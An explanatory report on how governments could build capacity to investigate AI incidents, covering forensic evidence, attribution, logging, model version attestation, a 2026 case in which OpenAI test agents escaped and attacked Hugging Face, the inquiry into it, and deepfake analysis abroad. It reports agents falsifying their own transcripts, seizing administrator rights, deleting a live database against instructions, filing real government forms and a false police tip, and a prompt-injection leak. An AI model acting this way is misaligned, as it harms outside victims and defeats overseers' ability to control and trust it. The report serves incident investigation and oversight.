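# How governments could build the capacity to investigate AI incidents: lessons from the spread of forensic laboratories

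## What an investigator needs to show that an AI system caused a harm

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or, in some definitions, nearly does. AI forensics is the investigation of the system afterwards, to a standard that a court or regulator could accept. The phrase sometimes also means using AI tools in ordinary detective work, which is a different subject. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed AI forensics as a discipline and gave it a first working definition, taking digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers, as their model.

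Over several decades, states have built laboratories that examine DNA, firearms and digital devices. Governments can learn from the successes and failures of these laboratories what they would need to investigate AI incidents. These lessons matter most for lower-income countries (here, any country outside the World Bank's high-income group), which tend to depend on evidence, tools and experts abroad. How far the lessons apply to AI depends on what an investigator has to prove, and from what evidence.

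### Incidents and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and related legal duties, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If the event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the OECD calls it a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares this definition with others and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes them. The EU's AI Act leaves them out of the "serious incidents" that companies must report, while California's SB 53 covers some kinds of deception by a model even if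 nobody has been harmed yet.

Two cases from 2025 show the difference between a harm and a vulnerability. Both involve AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a database to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. In July a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data, but nobody documented harm to a user. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) list both cases in a catalogue of 487 public records about agents and similar systems. Of these, 184 involve harm to a real party, and most of the others are vulnerabilities and demonstrations. They point out that this proportion reflects what people disclose and cannot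 serve as a failure rate.

### Cause, identity and responsibility

Once harm is established, an investigator still has to find out whether an AI system caused it, which system and version did so, and who is accountable for it. Attribution means tying an event to a system, a version, and a person or organisation. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

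In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) framed the causal question as whether the AI system did it, and why. They imagined an attacker who alters a delivery drone so that it drops its load on a person, then restores the original settings. An examiner who later seized the drone would find only the harmless settings. One of their suggestions was to compare how likely the suspect system and other models are to have made the observed decisions. Forensic scientists weigh DNA evidence by a similar comparison, but a model's output, unlike a person's DNA, can change from one test to the next.

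Even without a cover-up, it is often unclear whether an AI system caused a harm. Kumar and colleagues sorted their 487 records by the AI system's role. The agent itself acted in 380, the AI system was the target in 69, and a person acted on the system's output in 36. The remaining two record only what testers got a system to produce. Kumar and colleagues marked the role as debatable in 113 records, almost a quarter. Every case had a public source and a supporting quotation, so a police officer starting from a complaint would presumably find the role unclear more often.

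An investigator needs to establish which model was running when the harm occurred, because a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. Tests on this month's version may be tests of a different model. Responsibility is a legal question that technical findings inform but seldom settle. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain that runs from choices in training and design, through the conditions of use, to an error in how the agent handled its task. For example, an agent might send private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions, a trick known as prompt injection. The attacker wrote the instructions, the developer failed to filter them, and the business that deployed the agent may have given it more access than it needed.

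### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that an investigation depends first on what the investigator can obtain. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output), its training data and the record of how the developer built it. Grey-box access covers the logs, settings and connected documents of one deployment, but not the inside of the model. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and behaviour visible from outside. They acknowledge that real cases are messier. An investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without settings. Older work may also use the terms differently. For Schneider and Breitinger, white box meant access to source code, and grey box meant a compiled program whose memory use an examiner could watch.

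An investigation has four phases, whatever access the investigator has. In the collection phase, the investigator finds and copies the evidence. In the preservation phase, they keep the evidence unaltered and make sure they can prove it. To do this, they compute a hash of each file, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and maintain a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the evidence and what they did to it. In the analysis phase, they establish what happened and why. In the reporting phase, they present the findings and their uncertainty to the people who have to act on them.

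Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow one invented case through all four. A regulated financial firm deploys an AI assistant from an outside provider. The assistant draws on a system prompt (standing instructions), a retrieval store (a collection of documents from which software adds relevant passages to each request) and client histories, and it can execute transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause may have been poisoned data used for fine-tuning (additional training that adapts a finished model), a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, a prompt injection, the provider's update to the model, or weak authorisation checks. Several of these causes would look the same to a client.

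The provider, the firm and a regulator each investigate:

| | Provider (white box) | Firm (grey box) | Regulator (black box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings, as well as deployment records | Logs, prompts, client histories, retrieval store, records of tool use and policy checks | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preservation | Signed snapshots of weights and data | Frozen copy of the retrieval store; traces with hashes and timestamps | Transcripts and a version name, for a model that has since changed |
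| Analysis | A link between the steering and poisoned fine-tuning examples | The retrieval entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Systematic harmful behaviour in a surrogate, but no way to separate a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs |
| Confidence in the cause | High | Medium | Low |

A surrogate is a model that investigators build to imitate one they cannot inspect directly. In the report, the firm combines its own reconstruction with the provider's finding and grades each claim separately, so readers can see which parts depend on the provider's cooperation.

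Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these grades to a scenario they invented, and they warn that methods for tracing a large model's behaviour back to its training data are often approximate and difficult for others to reproduce. "High" is best read as higher than the other two. The provider has the best view of the evidence but may be liable for what it shows, so a regulator who adopts the provider's finding gains confidence about the cause but loses some independence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and no one has tried it on a body of real investigations.

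### Which evidence disappears first

Digital investigators have long worked by an order of volatility, a ranking of evidence by how fast it disappears, which tells them what to collect first. The usual reference is a 2002 guideline from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets technical standards for the internet. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version for AI systems, from the most fleeting to the most durable:

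1. The memory of the specialised chips that run the model, which new requests overwrite.
2. The assembled context window: everything the model received for one request, including the system prompt and retrieved passages.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The working memory of the host computer and of the software that runs the agent.
5. Logs of requests, responses and routing.
6. The retrieval store, which changes as people add and remove documents.
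7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and the memory it has accumulated.
8. The model's weights and saved checkpoints.
9. The training data and the record of how the developer produced the model.

With current tools, investigators can usually recover the chips' memory only if instruments were already running before the incident, and they can recover a context window only if some part of the system logged it. Forensic readiness, the practice of keeping logs and records in advance so that an investigation is possible later, is therefore important. Weights and training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the provider. In the financial case, the poisoned examples, which are the best evidence of the cause, are on the provider's servers, while the defrauded clients have only some chat transcripts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard this as a general pattern, in which the evidence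 that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to reach.

Who holds the decisive evidence depends on the cause of the harm. If the cause is a document in a firm's own retrieval store, the firm holds that evidence itself, but it still needs people with the time and skill to analyze it. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) works through an example in which a user reports false information in a synthesis produced by a research application. From a log of the agent's steps, the analyst could rule out invention by the model and doctored web pages, which left a poisoned knowledge base as the suspected cause. Finding where the bad content could have entered the program took far more work. An analysis of the source code returned 1,895 candidate function calls, which the analyst would have to inspect by hand without a tool to filter them.

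### The records an agent leaves, and the ones it should

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces a working agent leaves. They installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The richest source was the session transcript, which holds the user's messages, the model's visible reasoning and each tool call and its result. An examiner can often use it to trace an action back to a request. Separate records of scheduled tasks show actions that did not immediately follow a user message. Gruber and Hilgert would use this evidence to classify an action as directly instructed, the agent's interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, the agent's own initiative, or indeterminate.

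OpenClaw does not save the context window as the model received it, and its memory files may have changed by the time an examiner reads them. In the study, identical requests did not always leave identical traces. A request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a text file, so an examiner who looked only for the scheduled job might wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder. Configuration files and folder layouts did stay the same from run to run. The study covers one version of one agent on one operating system and leaves out working memory and network traffic, so its findings are a good guide to OpenClaw but only tentative for other systems.

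Most commercial agents run partly on a provider's servers, where no examiner can copy the disk, and the question becomes which records the provider should keep. Ezell and colleagues ask for three groups of them:

- activity logs, covering prompts, outside content, reasoning traces, and the inputs and outputs of every component;
- system documentation, including the exact version and a log of changes;
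- information about tools, including what the agent tried to do with each and what came back.

Ezell and colleagues would have the incident report include the system's exact version and the non-sensitive material, and have companies keep complete logs for investigators who ask. Public information was not enough for them to explain the Copilot flaw. They could tell that the software had failed to filter a malicious email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

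An investigator needs more records if someone has attacked the agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to set out what a security report on an agent should contain. It adds everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, the full chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task, the identity and permissions under which the agent acted, and its autonomy, both as designed and as exercised at the time. Recording both kinds of autonomy helps in assigning responsibility. Two agents may both be able to release code on their own, but a human may have approved the code in one case and not in the other. The experts also saw dangers in keeping so much information, since a compromised agent may falsify its own logs and an attacker might provoke an incident to get confidential material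 into a report.

The logs an investigator needs may already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that the AI developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they ordinarily stored nothing. If an assistant goes wrong over several weeks, like the one in the financial case, a 30-day limit could mean that the earliest logs are deleted before anyone complains. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but the EU has deferred its requirements for such systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues think that even six months may be too short if an attacker compromises a system gradually.

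### Model version attestation

Even with complete logs, an investigator needs to prove which model produced them. An investigator can re-examine a copied disk years later, but the provider of an AI service may have updated or retired the model by then. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, dated record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it.

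In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked the public documentation and programming interfaces of nine AI providers and found none that let an outsider verify that the model now answering requests is the one in the published safety evaluation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives results under general product names, without indicating which of the dated versions on sale produced them. Anthropic came closest because it names a fixed version, but customers still have to trust the company that this version is the one running. The study looked only at public material, so providers may well keep better records internally, but these would help an investigator only if the provider were willing or obliged to share them.

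Technical feasibility does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least for identifying the model itself. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can later confirm that two deployments are bit-for-bit identical. For providers that keep their models secret, *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a mathematical proof, which anyone could check on an ordinary computer, that an answer came from the named model, not a smaller or cheaper substitute. *AEX* (2026) aims more modestly for a signed record that ties a particular request to a particular response.

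It also matters who makes the record. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's own log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and contrasts it with a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The logbook may be honest, but a reader has to trust the crew. The paper proposes keeping the agent's log and adding a hardware component, not built by the operator, that attests to the platform on which the log was written. Even then, a single source probably could not provide everything Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask for. In their financial case, the provider knows the model version and the firm knows what its retrieval store contained that day, so a complete attestation would need records from both.

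### What a forensic laboratory does

A forensic laboratory takes in items from police or other investigators, documents their custody, examines them by set methods, and reports and testifies on the results. For DNA, the result is usually a profile, the set of values at agreed places in a person's DNA that laboratories compare. The International Organization for Standardization's standard on forensic analysis (ISO, 2025) requires suitable methods, proper controls and qualified staff, but leaves the recovery of digital data to a separate standard. Much of the language for judging laboratories also applies to AI. A backlog is the stock of cases that a laboratory has not finished within a set time. *Backlogs of Forensic DNA Evidence* (2010), from NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, sets the limit at 30 days from receipt, while some laboratories allow 90, so figures from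 different places may not be comparable. Validation means testing a method on material with known answers to learn how often and under what conditions it errs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's workflow has not yet had any such testing. A proficiency test checks a laboratory's work by giving it a trial sample whose answer the organisers already know. Accreditation is an outside body's formal finding that a laboratory is competent to carry out named methods, usually under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025.

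## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: who was able to investigate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a small team of outside researchers whom OpenAI invited examined the evidence. Governments played a much smaller part, even in California and the EU, which already had laws on reporting AI incidents.

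### What the victim and the developer could see

Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. Its security team tried to use AI models to analyze the attack, but the models refused, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They probably refused because AI companies set their models to decline requests that look like help with hacking, and questions about a past hack can look similar. The outside researchers ran into similar filters a few weeks later, but they were working at OpenAI, which switched them off. An investigator without that relationship would have needed another tool.

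Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but OpenAI held the records that showed whose agent it was. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the sequence of events from OpenAI's later account. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later an internal tool flagged unusual account activity. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July and took public responsibility the next day. OpenAI was the organisation best placed to attribute the attack, but for about a week it did not know that it was involved.

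OpenAI then investigated itself. In July, it promised a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, 2026). It hired advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and published a 37-page report on 26 August. The company acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Forlini noticed that the report leaves out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. The report also contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's account, published four weeks earlier, includes code and evidence from its systems.

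### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

Two nonprofits carried out the third investigation: METR, which tests the abilities and behaviour of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in some detail, giving a rare view of what an outside investigator of a leading AI company gets.

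The three of them worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited written reasoning. They also received a copy of the channel the agents had used to communicate, and recovered over 70,000 messages and files from it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. From this material they concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the channel and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

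METR and Redwood took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free credits to use its models. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in the six days, which a poorer state would struggle to find for one case. That excludes the investigators' time. Money alone might not have been enough, because the team also had usage limits that it describes as unusually high. OpenAI raised them from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) per minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

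The investigators had something close to grey-box access. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research prototype behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not check whether it would do the same again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

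OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property, and the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. OpenAI commented further, and in response the team made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

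### What the investigators could not ask

The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last of these. The following were out of scope:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents;
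- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose during training, and how to address it;
- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were;
- how far the security breach extended;
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident, and whether its planned remedies would work;
- events before 26 June or after 13 July, including earlier incidents during training and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems;
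- whether the agents used the same channel to attack anyone besides Hugging Face;
- whether the claims in OpenAI's own report were correct.

METR had wanted a broader investigation. The day before the agreement, it published a proposal for investigating such incidents that covered the first three topics on the list of exclusions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them in depth. Investigators would mainly try to establish what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

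The seven questions are mostly about the agents, and most of the exclusions are about the company. A court deciding whether OpenAI had been negligent would want to know what safeguards the company had, whether earlier incidents had given it warning, and how it responded. The inquiry could report little on any of this. On attribution, it largely showed which systems acted and how, but hardly addressed responsibility.

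### Gaps and false entries in the evidence

OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it used a simpler search meant to find every agent that had used the channel, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which duplicated the first set. To test whether this larger set was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the channel, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. This is a good check that investigators elsewhere could copy, but it was possible only because OpenAI had agreed to provide the larger set.

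The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, which an investigator needs to put events in order. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The team estimated the timestamps and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

The agents had also deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases the team found were small, easily recognised tests, and it found no sign of falsification on a larger scale. But its automated search had missed some known examples, so the true share is probably higher, and the team could not rule out subtler changes.

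There was a similar doubt about the messages. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them, according to a talk the company gave at a security conference. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered, since they saw several attempts to do so and no successes. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. Still, a court would expect a firmer chain of custody, because the company under investigation had held the evidence, on a system the agents had compromised, until it passed the evidence on.

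Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them all. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They call these agents "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis but often failed to highlight the most important findings. Checking the analysis by hand was difficult because the excerpts made little sense out of context.

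GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. They saw no specific instance of it lying, but said they might have missed one. They think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the inquiry could not have been done in six days without AI. Spot checks of this kind fall well short of what forensic laboratories mean by validation.

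### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics objected that an inquiry on these terms could not be independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and the analytical tools, and could remove material before publication. It also decides whom to invite after the next incident, so the investigators had a reason not to offend it. Some critics thought the team should have refused to continue without access to the earlier events. Arnold and Llerena's opinion article *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation* concluded that governments need an agency able to investigate AI incidents fully.

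Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say these considerations affected judgment calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI let them in while its own investigation was under way, answered their questions and shared more data when asked. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

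The terms look better than those of at least one earlier review. METR (2025) examined the methods OpenAI had used to test whether someone could retrain one of its open models for dangerous purposes. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the published text. In 2026 OpenAI could redact only non-public information, and the authors could tell readers when it had removed something important.

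The report also contains much that a company would prefer not to publish, including the number of agents involved and their efforts to falsify records, which counts against the idea that OpenAI controlled the findings. The critics' objection to the questions is stronger. The three researchers had a list of seven, and because their access was voluntary, they could not insist on adding to it. Honest answers to those seven could not make up for what the list left out. Refusing the terms would have been a protest, but would probably have left the public with only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts. Only an investigator with legal powers could have had both the access and the freedom to choose the questions.

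### What the law in California and the EU required

Neither of the two main laws on the subject required an outside investigation. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state. This breach of one company by another's AI agents was serious enough to produce three separate reports, but state officials said that it did not meet the law's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. That may be because SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury.

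OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation after a notification, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. A regulator that has been notified may therefore still rely on the company to explain what happened.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Office soon used its power to demand information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews reporting, describes requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Office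 had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

The European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

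It is unclear whether the Act covers these events, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the breaches happened. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had already questioned that reading in October. If they are right, the Commission's powers would cover a model once it is on the market, but not necessarily the tests in which these agents escaped.

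### Federal steps in the United States

The US federal government had no comparable system in July and began to build one in October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes three steps taken within a few days. The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident with their models at once and repair the damage without delay. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for these reports. A day later, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the national standards institute NIST published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

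The guidance calls it a "control incident" when an agent seriously breaches its operator's limits and nobody told it to do so. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, so the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify, as would an escape that stopped before reaching a victim. The guidance has a separate category for near misses. Under the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report before systems resume operation.

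An event is not a control incident if its primary cause is an adversary who directed the agent, for example through a prompt injection. This distinction is sensible, but a developer often cannot make it without investigating. In the invented case of the financial assistant, the client could not have made it. Under voluntary guidance, the developer decides which kind of event it was.

Congress has moved more slowly. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). On 2 December, two House subcommittees held a hearing on incidents of this kind. Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that agencies were not enforcing the laws they already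 had (Johnson 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Another House subcommittee scheduled a hearing for 10 December on the country's readiness for a major AI incident. Lawyers and lawmakers also debated whether existing law, either the main federal statute on computer hacking or consumer protection rules, could make a company liable for what its agents did, but found no clear answer (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

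### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief takes the Hugging Face attack as its main example of what the reporting laws miss. The public learned of that incident and others like it, GovAI observes, only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government testers. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
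2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports;
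7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

Several of these would have directly helped in this case. The second would remove the doubt about whether tests count. The third could have let investigators set their own questions. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which had to wait for OpenAI to identify the attacker, and the fifth could have given investigators the missing timestamps.

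The sixth is harder to judge. Hoefer explains that a company might hold back because a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A safe harbour may therefore produce more reports, but it could also make it harder for a victim to establish responsibility. Much would depend on whether it protected only the report or the underlying evidence as well.

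### Anthropic's disclosures in October

The next set of incidents involved public bodies. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use. In one case, which Hoefer describes, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

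In July, another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so requiring companies to report incidents immediately would have shortened the delay only slightly. Requiring them to monitor test agents closely and review the agents' logs soon after each test would have helped more.

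Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It had found the actions by reviewing its own records and reported the visa applications to the government. The State Department had the forms and the police had the tip, but Anthropic had the logs that tied them to an AI model.

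## Suspected deepfakes in lower-income countries: help from experts abroad

A deepfake is a recording, image or video that someone has generated or altered with AI, usually to imitate a real person. Lower-income countries already have to investigate suspected deepfakes in election campaigns, armed conflicts, sexual abuse and fraud. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the Guardian drew on an analysis by the database to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". Investigators of a suspected deepfake usually have the main evidence from the start because the file is circulating online, whereas in the Hugging Face case OpenAI held the decisive evidence. They may still lack a tool to analyze the file or an expert to interpret the results.

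### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups refer suspicious files to it. Specialists in media forensics and deepfakes analyze the files, sometimes with several teams working on the same one, and WITNESS then explains the findings in language a fact-checker can use. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* describes the service as meant for content that could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights, which would exclude a routine police fraud case.

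WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, a summary of its standard for detection tools, breaks down the Force's cases from roughly the first two years but gives no total. Partners in Africa sent 30% of the cases, those in Asia and Europe 28% each, and those in Latin America 14%. Audio recordings made up 64%, videos 31% and images 5%. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the Force's cases in a set of test files, with case numbers up to 85. If the numbering has no gaps, the Force had handled at least 85 cases by July 2025, or about three a month. WITNESS calls the analysis timely but gives no turnaround time in either account, so an outsider cannot tell whether the Force has a backlog.

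The Force's capacity is limited. When WITNESS considered admitting more members, it warned in its *Expression of interest* form that this would depend on resources and on how much its partners could take on. The form describes the Force as working on some of the most difficult deepfake cases.

In 36% of the cases in the overview, some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result. Because of how the cases were selected, this share is probably higher than it would be in a random sample of suspicious files. In a third of cases, the experts also used other methods, such as examining a file's metadata or tracking related accounts.

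### Cases the experts could and could not settle

In Mexico, an upper-middle-income country, a widely shared image seemed to show then President López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo. Journalists ran the original photo and a manipulated version through several public detectors, which gave conflicting results, and one flagged the original as manipulated. The Force settled the matter with high confidence using better tools, according to anlen (2025), in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*. In this case the journalists lacked access to better tools, a problem that experts abroad could solve.

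A leaked walkie-talkie recording from Sudan, a low-income country at war, allegedly captured military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. Developers had not trained their detection tools on radio traffic, which is often at different frequencies from the recordings they had used. The analysts reported low confidence, and the case stayed inconclusive. As anlen puts it, "no answer was better than a bad one". That is the right standard for a laboratory, but it meant that a possible record of a war crime was neither confirmed nor discredited.

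In Ghana, a lower-middle-income country, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts confirmed that the video was authentic. It showed a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter from several camera angles, which would have been very hard to fake at the time. In *TRIED*, their report on WITNESS's standard, anlen and Wojciak (2025) explain that it is harder to prove that nobody manipulated a file than to find manipulation. If a detector finds no traces of AI, there may be none, or it may have missed them. Investigators in Ghana, unlike experts abroad, had the option of finding people who had been in the crowd.

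The case closest to ordinary forensic work came from Georgia, an upper-middle-income country, where someone had presented a video as evidence in legal proceedings against protesters. A detection tool flagged the video as AI-manipulated. The Force's experts found that the tool had reacted to blurred sections and a red circle marking an important area, both standard edits. A court relying on the tool alone could have treated a genuine video as a fabrication. Wojciak and anlen (2025) use the case in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* to argue that human experts are essential.

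Experts abroad also have weaknesses that better software will not remove. The Force's analysts said several times that their analysis had suffered because they did not know the local language or context. They had to accept the tools' results and could not spot likely errors. In a case about a supposed recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales, a linguist and native Spanish speaker recognised speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped confirm it was authentic. A country without a laboratory may have many people who could do that, so it can contribute to the analysis as well as receive it.

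### Why detectors lose accuracy

Most detectors are AI models trained on real and synthetic examples to recognise the faint traces that AI generation leaves in a file. A detector can therefore fail because something has erased the traces, or because its training did not teach it to recognise them.

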